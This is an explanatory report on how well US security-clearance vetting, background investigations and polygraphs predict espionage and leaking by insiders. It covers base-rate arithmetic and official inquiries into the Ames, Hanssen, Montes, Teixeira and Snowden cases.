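# How well background investigations and polygraphs predict spying and leaking by insiders

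## What does vetting try to predict, and how could anyone tell whether it works?

Personnel vetting is how a government or other employer checks whether it can trust a person with access to secrets, both before granting access and for as long as the person keeps it. It aims to keep out, or catch early, insiders, meaning people who use their authorised access to spy, leak, steal or sabotage. The methods include questionnaires, searches of police and credit records, interviews, polygraph examinations and, more recently, automated record checks on people already at work. Firms that train AI models face a similar problem with their staff, because copying a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up) is enough to obtain the model.

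### How a US clearance decision works

In the United States the central decision is whether to grant a security clearance, which makes a person eligible to see information classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. An applicant first needs a conditional job offer and an agency willing to sponsor them, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The applicant then fills in a questionnaire, which for clearances has long been Standard Form 86 (SF-86). It covers homes, jobs, foreign connections, drug use, mental health and much else. The White House approved a replacement form in November 2023 (Federal News Network, *Goodbye SF-86?*, 2024), but it has barely entered use. Agencies collected little more than 300 copies between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*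 (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform across agencies.

The agency next runs quick checks of credit, citizenship and police databases, and may let the applicant start work or hold an interim clearance based on the results. About 80% of people start before a final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data.

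The background investigation collects records, interviews and the applicant's own answers about past conduct. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95% of these investigations. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, its investigators may search police, court, employer, school and credit records, and may question the applicant and the applicant's friends, co-workers, landlords, relatives and neighbours. Any finding that could count against the applicant is called issue information.

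An official at the sponsoring agency then decides whether the findings should bar access, a step called adjudication. Since 2017, all agencies have had to use the thirteen guidelines in the directive *SEAD 4*, which range from allegiance and foreign influence to debt, alcohol, drugs and crime. Few facts bar a person automatically. According to *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), adjudicators weigh how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was and what has changed since. Under the standard in DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), the applicant must be "an acceptable security risk", so a clearance does not mean that the risk is zero. Most agencies require nothing further, but some intelligence and law enforcement agencies also require a polygraph examination, in which an examiner asks questions while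 an instrument records heart rate and other bodily responses.

Until recently, many cleared people then had a periodic reinvestigation every five to ten years. DCSA stopped offering these, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Continuous vetting has replaced them. It combines a fresh questionnaire every five years with automated searches of data on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit and public records, plus whatever an agency adds. People in national security positions were enrolled first. The Performance Accountability Council counted 78% of federal employees, contractors and service members in the programme in mid-2026 and expects full enrolment in September 2028, although Walsh and colleagues write that all of them are now in it.

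### Past misconduct, ordinary misconduct and espionage

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court described a security clearance as "only an attempt to predict" a person's "possible future behavior", and quoted an earlier court's view that such decisions are "an inexact science at best". The case concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base in Washington state that refitted Trident nuclear submarines. He lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier convictions that he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. The justices said such predictions are difficult partly because an adjudicator has to guess both what the applicant will do and what outsiders may one day do to put pressure on him.

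The justices also held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of the Navy's judgment, reasoning that an outside body cannot decide what margin of error is acceptable. The ruling closed off one way that someone outside the agencies might have examined how accurate the forecasts are.

People often conflate three claims about vetting that need quite different evidence. The most modest is that vetting finds past misconduct. A stronger claim is that it predicts ordinary misconduct, such as drinking on the job, fraud or carelessness with documents. The third, which would justify most of the expense, is that it predicts espionage or leaking.

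There is plenty of evidence that vetting finds misconduct. In *Sources of Information and Issues Leading to Clearance Revocations*, Fischer and Morgan (2002) coded 864 cases in which the US Defense Department revoked a clearance in fiscal year 1998. Most involved drug use, alcohol abuse, crime, money problems or a broad category called personal conduct. Very few involved allegiance. The study shows that the system detects such problems and acts on them, but it cannot show how many of these people would have betrayed a secret, because they all lost access. The measure is also somewhat circular, because a source of information counted as productive when it contributed to a revocation, which means the system's methods were judged by its own decisions.

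Predicting espionage from past misconduct relies on an inference that can be disputed. Someone who breaks rules about drugs may also break rules about secrets, and someone in debt has a reason to sell them. But a disciplined spy whose finances are in order gives investigators no such signs to find. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, raised this problem for the screening of job applicants, where examiners must infer future behaviour from past acts that may be quite different. To show how complicated such screening is, it gave the example of whether past use of illegal drugs, or lying about it, predicts future spying.

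### The arithmetic of rare offenders

Even a good forecasting method has problems when what it predicts is rare. The base rate is the share of the screened population that has the condition sought, such as being a spy. Sensitivity is the share of true offenders whom a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags. Predictive validity is how well a measure predicts the later conduct it is meant to predict.

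Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. The chance that a flagged person is an offender is then

s·b / (s·b + f·(1−b))

The numerator is the share of the population who are offenders and are flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share who are innocent and are flagged.

Suppose 10 people in a hypothetical population of 100,000 are or will become offenders. A vetting process with 50% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would flag 5 of them, along with about 1,000 of the other 99,990 people. Only about 0.5% of the people flagged would be offenders. The table varies one number at a time.

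| Case | Offenders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 offenders in 100,000; s = 50%, f = 1% | 5 | about 1,000 | about 0.5% |
| Same, but s = 100% | 10 | about 1,000 | about 1% |
| Same as the top row, but f = 0.1% | 5 | about 100 | about 5% |
| Same as the top row, but 10,000 offenders in 100,000 | 5,000 | 900 | about 85% |

Perfect sensitivity would barely raise the chance that a flag is right, because innocent people would still far outnumber guilty ones among those flagged. Cutting the false positive rate helps more, but for a flag to be right even half the time, the rate would have to fall to about 0.005%, or 5 innocent people flagged in the whole population.

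The flag is still informative. In the top row it raises the chance of guilt from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200, a fifty-fold increase, and those who pass are about half as risky as the population they came from. Its usefulness depends on how the agency responds. Giving 1,005 people a second interview is a tolerable burden for finding 5 offenders, but dismissing them all would seriously harm 1,000 innocent people. The National Research Council did a similar calculation for the polygraph, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. It advised agencies that use the test at all to treat a failed examination as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against the employee.

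The bottom row of the table shows why people who work in vetting can sincerely believe in it. If one applicant in ten has hidden some drug use, the same process is right about 85% of the time when it flags someone for it. Investigators see such confirmations constantly, but they don't show how well the process works against spies, who are perhaps a thousand times rarer.

Nobody knows how rare insiders who spy or leak are. The National Research Council could only presume that the proportion was extremely low. The cleared population is also hard to count. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2014), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found five parts of the Defense Department whose databases listed more employees as eligible for classified access than they employed in total. Apparently some offices did not update the records when people left.

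### Why nobody can run the obvious test

To test directly whether vetting predicts spying, an agency would have to investigate every applicant, record the findings, admit them all regardless, and count who spied over the next twenty or thirty years. No agency will do this, because it would mean giving secrets to the people it trusts least. Refused applicants therefore never get the chance to spy, and no one can check whether refusing them was right. Egan's record may have correctly marked him as a danger to the submarine fleet, or the Navy may have turned away a harmless man, and nothing that happened afterwards could show which.

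Records of cleared staff can't show how many spies vetting kept out, because they don't include what refused applicants would have done. Suppose two agencies each receive 100,000 applications and refuse 1,000. At the first, 20 applicants would have become spies if admitted, and vetting stops 10 of them. At the second, 10 would have become spies, and vetting stops none. Both agencies end up with 99,000 cleared people, 10 of them spies, so their records look identical even though vetting halved the number of spies at the first and made no difference at the second.

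This is why the fact that most spies were cleared, often cited after a scandal, does not prove that vetting fails. All 20 spies at the two agencies held clearances, because a clearance gave them access to secrets they could sell. The same would be true if vetting had stopped 99 would-be spies for every one it let through. Showing that vetting failed takes further evidence, such as clear warnings in the file that investigators ignored.

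The fact that few cleared people spy doesn't show that vetting works either, because hardly anyone spies in any case. In a population with 10 offenders per 100,000, approving every application unread would be the right decision 99.99% of the time.

Undetected spies also distort any study of vetting, because researchers have to count them as loyal. An undetected spy who passed vetting is recorded as a success for vetting, and one who was flagged is recorded as a false alarm. Spies who are caught probably also differ from those who aren't. If careless, indebted or hard-drinking spies are caught more often, the known cases will exaggerate how visible the warning signs are.

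The shortage of known cases also makes accuracy hard to measure. Suppose researchers find 10 confirmed offenders and vetting had flagged 5 of them. The best estimate of sensitivity is 50%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to about 81%. The result is therefore consistent with vetting that catches anywhere from one offender in five to four in five. A hundred cases would narrow the range to roughly 40% to 60%, but gathering that many would probably mean pooling cases from many agencies over several decades, during which the methods, motives and secrets all changed.

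Deterrence counts in vetting's favour, but it is the hardest effect to observe. Someone who plans to spy, or merely has something to hide, may decide not to apply, and so leave no record. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably has some deterrent value, and pointed out that this depends on what people believe about the test rather than on its accuracy. A method could therefore reduce spying even if it couldn't identify any spies. The successes of early intervention are similarly hard to see. If an agency learns of an employee's debts and moves him to other work, nobody can tell whether he would otherwise have spied or leaked.

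Official statistics do not fill these gaps. The Performance Accountability Council publishes the number of days a case takes, the backlog, enrolment in continuous vetting and the number of alerts, separating new alerts from those that staff or colleagues had already reported. A new alert is evidence that the checks find information that had not been reported, but none of the published indicators measures how many cleared people later offend. In 2014, GAO asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for measures of how well the process of revoking clearances works. The office responded by collecting counts of denials, revocations and appeals, and GAO still lists the request as open.

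Researchers mostly have to rely on the files of insiders who were caught, which can't show what predicts spying unless they are compared with the files of loyal colleagues. If 40% of caught spies had heavy debts, debt would help identify spies only if a smaller share of their loyal colleagues had them. If that share were 4%, someone with heavy debts would be about ten times as likely to be a spy as the average cleared person. But if 10 in every 100,000 cleared people were spies, about 999 of every 1,000 people with heavy debts would still be innocent.

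## Why did vetting not stop Ames, Hanssen and Montes?

Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) all held clearances throughout their spying at those agencies. Each case led to an official inquiry because vetting had failed, so the three cases can't show how often vetting fails or how many spies it has kept out. But the inquiries record what officials knew and when, which makes it possible to ask whether there was good reason to act at the time or only in hindsight.

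### Ames before he started spying

The fullest public account of the Ames case is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which relies heavily on a longer investigation by the CIA Inspector General. Ames became a full-time CIA clerk in 1962. During his entrance polygraph, which he passed, he admitted that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a liquor store's delivery bicycle. A background investigation found nothing against him in police or credit records. Another, in February 1983, described him as a social drinker and found no serious alcohol problem.

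Other people in the CIA knew about Ames's drinking. In Mexico City, where he worked from 1981 to 1983, he had a loud, drunken argument with a Cuban official at an embassy reception. After a traffic accident, he was too drunk to answer police questions. One supervisor asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse, and he received one counselling session. The table lists his drinking and other warning signs that the committee found.

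| When | What people noticed | Who knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 and 1974 | Drunkenness at two successive Christmases | Office of Security | Memos in his security file, which his supervisors apparently never saw |
| 1976 | A briefcase of classified papers left on a New York subway train | CIA and FBI | Apparently a verbal reprimand |
| 1981–83 | Heavy drinking in Mexico City | Supervisors there, who told headquarters | One counselling session; his next supervisors did not know |
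| 1985–86 | Unreported meetings with a Soviet official | FBI and a CIA field office | The FBI asked for reports, which never came |
| 1986–89 | Lavish spending and frequent drunkenness in Rome | Colleagues, the security officer and the senior CIA officer there | A spoken warning about drink; nothing in his file |
| November 1989 | Wealth that his salary could not explain | CIA Counterintelligence Center | A financial inquiry that stalled |
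| April 1991 | Co-workers' doubts about his spending and conduct | Office of Security | A finding that there were no counterintelligence implications |

The committee thought that Ames's drunkenness and carelessness should have led supervisors to reconsider his employment. The CIA Inspector General agreed that managers had been far too tolerant, but concluded that alcohol abuse does not predict espionage, because there are so many heavy drinkers and so few spies. Several managers said that drinking was common in the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs agents abroad, and that some of Ames's colleagues were much worse.

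In September 1983 Ames became chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, one of the CIA's most sensitive posts, where he could learn about every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers. Nobody at the time could have inferred from his drinking that he would spy. But he drank heavily and had a record of mislaying secrets, and by ordinary standards of fitness for a job, that was reason enough to choose someone else.

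The CIA also missed a chance to limit Ames's access to secrets without having to judge his character. In April 1984 he gave notice that he intended to marry Rosario Casas, a Colombian. A background investigation and a polygraph turned up nothing against her, but the counterintelligence staff recommended moving Ames to a less sensitive job because his future wife was a foreign national. The committee dates this recommendation to February 1985, two months before Ames offered his services to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. The head of the directorate accepted it, but nobody carried it out. A transfer would have limited what else Ames could learn, though he would still have known the secrets he had already seen.

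Ames said he decided to spy because of money. When he separated from his first wife in October 1983, he agreed to pay her $12,600 in instalments and to take on debts of $33,350. He later told the committee's chairman that this "was not a truly desperate situation". Many divorcing employees have similar debts, so investigators who found his would have had little reason to single him out. The checks were also badly timed. His 1983 background investigation came eight months before the separation, and his next polygraph came a year after he had started spying.

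### The polygraphs of 1986 and 1991

On 16 April 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left a letter asking for $50,000. The KGB paid him the following month. In June he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's best Soviet sources. The Soviet authorities arrested one agent after another and, by the committee's count, executed ten.

In May 1986 the CIA gave Ames a routine polygraph, his first for ten years. He later said he had been "very anxious and tremendously worried". The examiner asked about contacts with foreign intelligence services, disclosure of classified information and money. Ames reacted strongly when asked whether a foreign service had "pitched" him, meaning asked him to work for it. Invited to explain, he said that he had helped to pitch Soviet officials himself, that a recent defector might have made his name known to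 the Soviets, and that he was worried about an approach in Rome, his next post. The examiner decided that Ames had now voiced his worries, ran the questions again and passed him, and supervisors agreed with the result.

The second test, in April 1991, went similarly. Ames showed no reaction when asked whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service or was hiding financial difficulties, but his responses to questions about concealed contacts with foreigners suggested deception. After several hours the examiner stopped and called the test incomplete. Four days later a different examiner tested him and saw no such reaction, so Ames passed. The first examiner wrote in a file note that Ames was probably not a spy, but that his unexplained money left some doubt.

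Specialists disagree about what went wrong with Ames's polygraphs. FBI examiners who reviewed the 1986 charts in June 1993 thought that nobody had resolved his reaction to the pitch question. They also saw significant signs of deception on the questions about disclosing secrets, which the CIA examiner had apparently missed. But by then the FBI was investigating Ames intensively, and examiners who know that a man is the chief suspect may find it easier to see deception in his charts. Several current and former polygraph examiners told the Inspector General that the problem was the testing rather than the chart reading. They thought that overly friendly examiners had left Ames without enough fear of detection to produce reliable reactions, so both sets of charts were invalid.

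On either account, the polygraph procedure had a weakness, because examiners decided whether a reaction came from guilt or from something harmless mainly by asking Ames himself. He was an experienced intelligence officer whose legitimate work involved Soviets, so he could always offer a harmless explanation. He said the KGB never trained him to beat the test and only advised him to relax.

Ames also said he might not have decided to spy in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. But he said that passing it gave him confidence and reduced his anxiety. His word is the only evidence for either claim, and people often misremember why they did things.

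### How Ames's money exposed him

In November 1989 a colleague told the Counterintelligence Center that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. The tip was unusually good because the colleague knew that the CIA had lost its Soviet agents in 1985 and 1986 and that Ames had known about the cases. The colleague also knew that Ames had seemed short of money before he went to Rome, and that his wife's family was not rich, although Ames had been telling people it was.

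An investigator soon found that Ames had bought a house for $540,000, with no sign of a mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury Department supplied records of three large cash transactions: deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lire for $22,107. Then the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. When he came back, his superiors gave him other leads they thought were more urgent. A routine credit check in September 1990 showed nothing unusual.

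By the autumn of 1990 the investigators wanted to vet Ames again with a background investigation and a polygraph, but they decided to wait until he was next due so that he would not become suspicious. The background investigation, in April 1991, was thorough. Co-workers told the CIA that Ames had paid cash for his house, spent more than his salary could account for, left his safe open and drank at lunch. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took the remark back. Yet the investigator on the case thought there was nothing new in the report, and a security officer concluded that it had no implications for counterintelligence. The polygraph examiners never saw the report, because it reached the Office of Security on the day of the first test.

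The background interviews had collected accurate and damaging information, but the investigators became less suspicious once Ames had passed the polygraph. A CIA officer in Bogotá then reported, on thin evidence, that Rosario's family was well connected and financially stable. By the autumn of 1991 the investigators had put the inquiry on hold.

A search for whoever had betrayed the Soviet agents revived the inquiry into Ames's finances. In the summer of 1991 a joint CIA-FBI team began to list everyone who had known about the lost cases, and the following spring it decided to finish that inquiry. Credit card companies reported that Ames and his wife were charging up to $30,000 a month. Bank records showed about $1 million in transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits that did not come from his salary. Many deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet embassy official. The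 FBI took over in 1993, found a torn note in his rubbish about a clandestine meeting, and arrested him in February 1994.

The CIA Inspector General thought that failing to staff the financial inquiry properly had delayed Ames's identification by at least two years. Officials had enough information to pursue the inquiry at the time. The colleague's tip was specific, the purchase of the house confirmed part of it, and they could have checked the rest against bank records without alerting Ames. Security officials later said they had not known that the law allowed them to request those records. Ames expected someone to ask about the house, "but no one ever did." Questioning him might have achieved less than checking the records, since he had prepared a notarised letter stating that the house was a gift from his mother-in-law.

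### Hanssen: two decades with few checks

Hanssen began spying in November 1979, three years after he joined the FBI, and continued intermittently until February 2001, according to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. He gave away the identities of dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed, according to a summary from the same office. If he had no earlier dealings with Moscow, the checks before he was hired could not have found any espionage. Only later checks could have caught him, and the FBI made very few.

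Hanssen never took a polygraph in his 25-year career, and only one background investigation covered his finances, according to the Deseret News article *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that the FBI also did not require him to disclose his finances, although he had almost unchecked access to secret files.

The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, examined the bureau's security in *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002). It found that the FBI had missed repeated warning signs about Hanssen and had violated a presidential order on financial disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*. Hanssen told the commission how he had installed unauthorised software on his office computers, as Government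 Executive reported in *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002). His brother-in-law, another FBI agent, has said that he told a supervisor in 1990 about unexplained cash in Hanssen's home, and that nothing came of it.

Acting on either signal would have been reasonable. Anyone who installs unauthorised software on a machine that handles secrets should have to explain it, and a supervisor who hears about hidden cash can ask for bank records. The order required financial disclosure even without a signal. But it dates from the Clinton administration, so it did not cover at least the first thirteen years of Hanssen's spying, and a spy can leave money off a disclosure form.

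Hanssen's case supports polygraph testing less strongly than the outcry after his arrest implied. The commission recommended testing FBI employees with highly classified access every five years, according to PBS's *Judge William Webster, Director of the Security Review Commission*. But Ames had passed two tests five years apart while spying. Hanssen might have failed a test or confessed, and expecting one might have deterred him from spying, but he never took one, so his case provides no evidence about how well polygraphs detect spies.

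Vetting played no part in catching Hanssen. For several years the FBI's main suspect was an innocent CIA officer. In 2000, the bureau bought a KGB file from a former Russian intelligence officer. The file contained a recording of the spy's voice, which FBI staff recognised as Hanssen's, and a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it.

### Montes: a recruit before she was an employee

Unlike Ames and Hanssen, Ana Montes was already working for a foreign intelligence service when DIA hired her. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, while she was a clerk at the Justice Department and a graduate student in Washington. She travelled secretly to Cuba before joining DIA as an analyst in September 1985, and later became its leading specialist on Cuba. *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General,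 examines her case.

In principle, checks before hiring could have uncovered Montes's espionage, because she had already been recruited and had already made the trip to Cuba. But only a handful of people knew, and they had every reason to keep quiet. Montes also showed few of the usual warning signs. She was a disciplined and admired worker, had no serious debts, and took little money from the Cubans. She spied because she objected to US policy in Latin America. She had voiced that objection openly as a student, so an investigator who asked the right acquaintances could have heard about it. But the opinion was lawful, and many other applicants of her generation had voiced it too, nearly all of them loyal. Rejecting her for it would have been hard to defend in 1985.

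DIA first polygraphed her in 1994, nine years after she joined. She passed, and said after her arrest that the Cubans had coached her.

Two years later a colleague told a DIA security officer that he suspected Montes might be under the influence of Cuban intelligence. This tip was much harder to follow up than the one about Ames, because it rested on her behaviour and the colleague's unease, with no house or bank account to examine. The security officer interviewed her and had some doubts about her answers, but found nothing that justified going further. That was probably a fair decision given what was known at the time, because few offices could accept a standard that allowed an excellent analyst to be dismissed because a co-worker was uneasy about her.

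In 2000, four years after the report, the same officer learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent inside the US government. One clue was that the agent had visited the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The officer searched DIA's travel records, found Montes's name and remembered the interview. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. Ordinary vetting had cleared her at every stage, but a colleague's recorded suspicion helped to identify her once better evidence came from another source.

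### Innocent colleagues with the same warning signs

The Ames inquiry also describes innocent people who looked guilty. In 1988, a year before the tip about Ames, a CIA employee reported that another officer in the Soviet division was spending far more than he earned. This officer had known about some of the lost cases, had trouble with routine polygraphs, and had made damaging admissions during them, though none about security. He seemed, if anything, a better suspect than Ames, who had passed his polygraph in 1986. A year-long investigation established that the money came from his spouse's inheritance, but the CIA still removed him from sensitive work. The case also took up much of the time of the only investigator assigned to the lost agents.

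That history makes the slow response to Ames easier to understand. He too claimed that his money came from his wife's family, and the last time investigators had heard such a story, it was true. Elsewhere in the CIA, an inquiry into a possible spy in one office reviewed 90 employees and identified 10 suspects. The investigator complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

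The joint team made progress by first asking who had known the lost secrets. It counted 198 CIA employees with access to the betrayed cases and picked 29 for priority attention. If one of the 198 was a spy, the base rate in that group was about 0.5%, fifty times the rate of 10 in 100,000 used in the earlier examples. At that rate, even a fairly weak sign such as unexplained wealth is worth checking in everyone. However, the team examined only Ames's finances, because he was the only one already reported over money, so nobody knows how many of the other 28 also had money that was hard to explain.

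The case of Edward Lee Howard, who betrayed some of the same operations, is hard to classify as a success or a failure for vetting. The CIA hired him in 1981 and briefed him on its Moscow operations. In 1983 he made damaging admissions during a polygraph, and the agency dismissed him before he had gone to the Soviets. The test had identified an unsuitable employee, just as a later one helped expose Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer. But Howard still knew the secrets and resented losing his job. Late in 1984 he decided to take revenge, and the CIA believes he met the KGB in January 1985.

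## Why did vetting not stop Snowden and Teixeira?

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira were computer technicians whose jobs gave them access to far more secret material than their work required. Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave documents about its surveillance programmes to journalists in 2013. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Both held Top Secret clearances, and in each case someone in the government already knew of conduct that might have justified closer scrutiny.

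Vetting can fail in four ways, which call for different remedies. Investigators may miss a warning sign. Adjudicators may know about one and grant the clearance anyway, which can be a mistake or a fair decision that turns out badly. Officials who know about a warning sign may not tell the insider's supervisors or his next employer. Colleagues may see suspicious conduct at work and not report it. More thorough background investigations would fix only the first problem.

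### What the clearance process knew about Teixeira

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019. His background investigation turned up "some negative information", according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). Adjudicators weighed it under the federal guidelines and on 29 June 2021 cleared him for Top Secret material and Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of intelligence with extra restrictions.

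The inspector general's summary does not specify the negative information, but court filings describe a likely candidate. Prosecutors wrote that Teixeira's school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate overheard him talking about Molotov cocktails, guns at the school and racial threats. Fortune (2023) reported that police then refused him a firearms card because they were concerned about those remarks. His public defender replied that the school incident had led to a thorough investigation and that Teixeira returned to class after a psychiatric evaluation, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord*. He obtained a gun permit in 2020.

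If this was what the adjudicators saw, clearing Teixeira was defensible. He had been about 16 at the time, the school had let him back, and the authorities had since allowed him to have a gun. Threatening talk is better evidence that someone might be violent than that he might leak. Prosecutors also cited violent messages on the chat platform, including one about turning a minivan into an "assassination van", but he sent that one in February 2023, long after he was cleared.

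Withholding the information from his unit is harder to defend. The adjudicators told the unit that Teixeira had his clearance but not what the investigation had found, because they did not routinely share such details. The inspector general thought that the findings could have justified enhanced monitoring, and that the unit might have reacted faster to his later conduct if it had known about them. The point about monitoring is stronger, because his supervisors soon had much better evidence than an old school suspension and did not pass that on either.

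### What Teixeira's colleagues saw

Teixeira worked in an intelligence support squadron at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. He helped maintain several classified systems, including a network that carries Top Secret intelligence. He had to log on to the network to maintain it, but he did not need to read the intelligence on it.

The FBI believes Teixeira began posting secrets as early as February 2022. At first he rewrote passages in his own words. Around January 2023 he began taking documents home and posting photographs of them, because he worried about being caught copying them at work. Between those dates, colleagues noticed his interest in intelligence four times.

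| When | What colleagues noticed | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira viewing intelligence on Top Secret sites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
| 15 September 2022 | Teixeira viewing intelligence again and writing on a Post-it note | Told him to shred the note, without checking that he did, and to stop research he had no need for; wrote a memorandum |
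| 25 October 2022 | Very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing, and answers that seemed to draw on Top Secret material | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives"; wrote another memorandum |
| 30 January 2023 | Teixeira viewing intelligence once more | Wrote another memorandum; gave security officials a much milder account and no copies of the memoranda |

The inspector general concluded that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain knew they had to report these incidents in full and deliberately did not. Some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". The Air National Guard later disciplined 15 people, including the wing's commander, whom it removed from his post. But his supervisors apparently thought he was just nosy. Investigators found no evidence that they knew he was leaking, according to the Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's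 Unit following unauthorized disclosure*.

The unit's habits made that explanation plausible. Its leaders encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. Many staff believed that anyone with the right clearance and a login was allowed to read whatever was on the network, but the rules also require a "need to know", meaning that a person's duties must call for the information. Some thought that telling a supervisor counted as reporting an incident. Formal discipline for airmen in Teixeira's position required coordinating with a squadron in Maryland, so supervisors had a reason to settle for memoranda.

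The night shifts gave Teixeira further opportunities. When no intelligence mission was running, a crew of three stayed in the secure facility by themselves, mainly to keep the heating and ventilation working and answer the phones. One of them might spend hours alone in another part of the building. Printing was unmonitored, so anyone on the shift could read and print large amounts of intelligence unobserved.

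Prompt reporting could not have prevented the earliest leaks, because Teixeira had apparently been posting for about five months before anyone noticed him. But a full report in September 2022 would have reached security officials some four months before he began posting photographs. The inspector general estimated that reporting would probably have shortened the leaks by several months. That seems reasonable, because officials could have suspended his access without proving that he was leaking. Teixeira's supervisors had written records showing that he kept reading intelligence after they ordered him to stop, whereas the colleague who worried about Ana Montes could offer only a suspicion about her loyalty.

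The FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and that November a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

### What the CIA knew about Snowden

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) gives the most detailed official history of Snowden's clearances, but the committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his NSA colleagues. They relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. Snowden and other critics rejected the review's conclusions, and his supporters called them biased, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). Much of the dispute concerns his motives and honesty. The review's chronology of his security checks is more reliable because it draws mainly on agency records.

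Snowden had his first background investigation in 2005, for a job at a University of Maryland research centre. The only negative finding was that a woman who knew him did not recommend him for access to secrets. A counsellor he had seen recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph. Granting the clearance on that evidence was reasonable.

The CIA hired Snowden as a communications technician in August 2006 and learned much more about him. At his first overseas post, his supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. Snowden tampered with the software for his performance review, and later flew home for medical appointments after the agency refused his request to leave the post early. His supervisors recommended that he not return. He has since claimed that at the time he had ethical objections to the CIA's work, but the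 committee found no mention of them in the records of the counselling sessions.

In March 2009 an NSA contractor offered Snowden a job. On 31 March NSA security staff looked him up in a clearance database shared by the intelligence agencies, found nothing against him and approved his access a week later. The CIA's entry about him appeared too late for that check, and the database did not alert the NSA to it. The committee's published text blacks out the nature of the entry, but the committee thought it unclear whether the NSA would have treated him differently had it known.

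The same entry did stop him at the CIA. In September 2010 his employer, by then Dell, tried to move him to a job supporting the CIA's computer systems, and the agency refused to give him access. Dell put him on leave and then found him work that needed no clearance. In early 2012 he returned to NSA work as a systems administrator, and at the end of March he moved to its centre in Hawaii. The government had failed to share what it had already found, so the NSA gave broad access to its servers to a man the CIA had judged unfit for access to its own information.

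### What Snowden's reinvestigation missed

Between those two events, Snowden's periodic reinvestigation gave the NSA a second chance to learn what the CIA knew. US Investigations Services (USIS), a private contractor, completed the reinvestigation in May 2011 and reported nothing against him.

After the leaks, Frank Montoya, the National Counterintelligence Executive, reviewed Snowden's background-check file and found that it "did not present a comprehensive picture of Mr. Snowden", according to Government Executive's *Snowden's Background Check Deemed Inadequate* (2013). By the House committee's account of the review, the investigators never tried to confirm Snowden's CIA employment or speak to his CIA supervisors, and they did not check his account of a past security violation he had disclosed. Their only character references were the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. They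 also failed to pursue an unreported trip to India, according to ClearanceJobs' *Snowden's Background Check Found Lacking* (2013).

Most of these omissions are matters of fact that hindsight does not change, although Montoya knew the outcome, which can make any file look careless. A previous employer is one of the most obvious sources to ask about an employee, and this one had recently turned Snowden away.

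It is less certain that better vetting would have led to Snowden losing his clearance. The best evidence that it might have is the CIA's own refusal in 2010. But the published record from his time there mostly describes an insubordinate and immature employee, and managers usually treat such problems as disciplinary rather than security matters. An adjudicator would have given more weight to the security violation and the trip abroad, depending on details that are not public. A proper reinvestigation would probably have raised questions and delayed a decision, and it could have led to a refusal.

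To stop Snowden, the investigation would also have had to judge him by his character, because he may not have leaked anything yet. The committee dates his mass downloading to 12 July 2012, fourteen months after USIS finished its investigation. He took a polygraph in early 2012 for the move to Hawaii. The first examination was inconclusive and he passed the second. If he had not yet taken anything, even a perfectly accurate test for past leaking would have cleared him.

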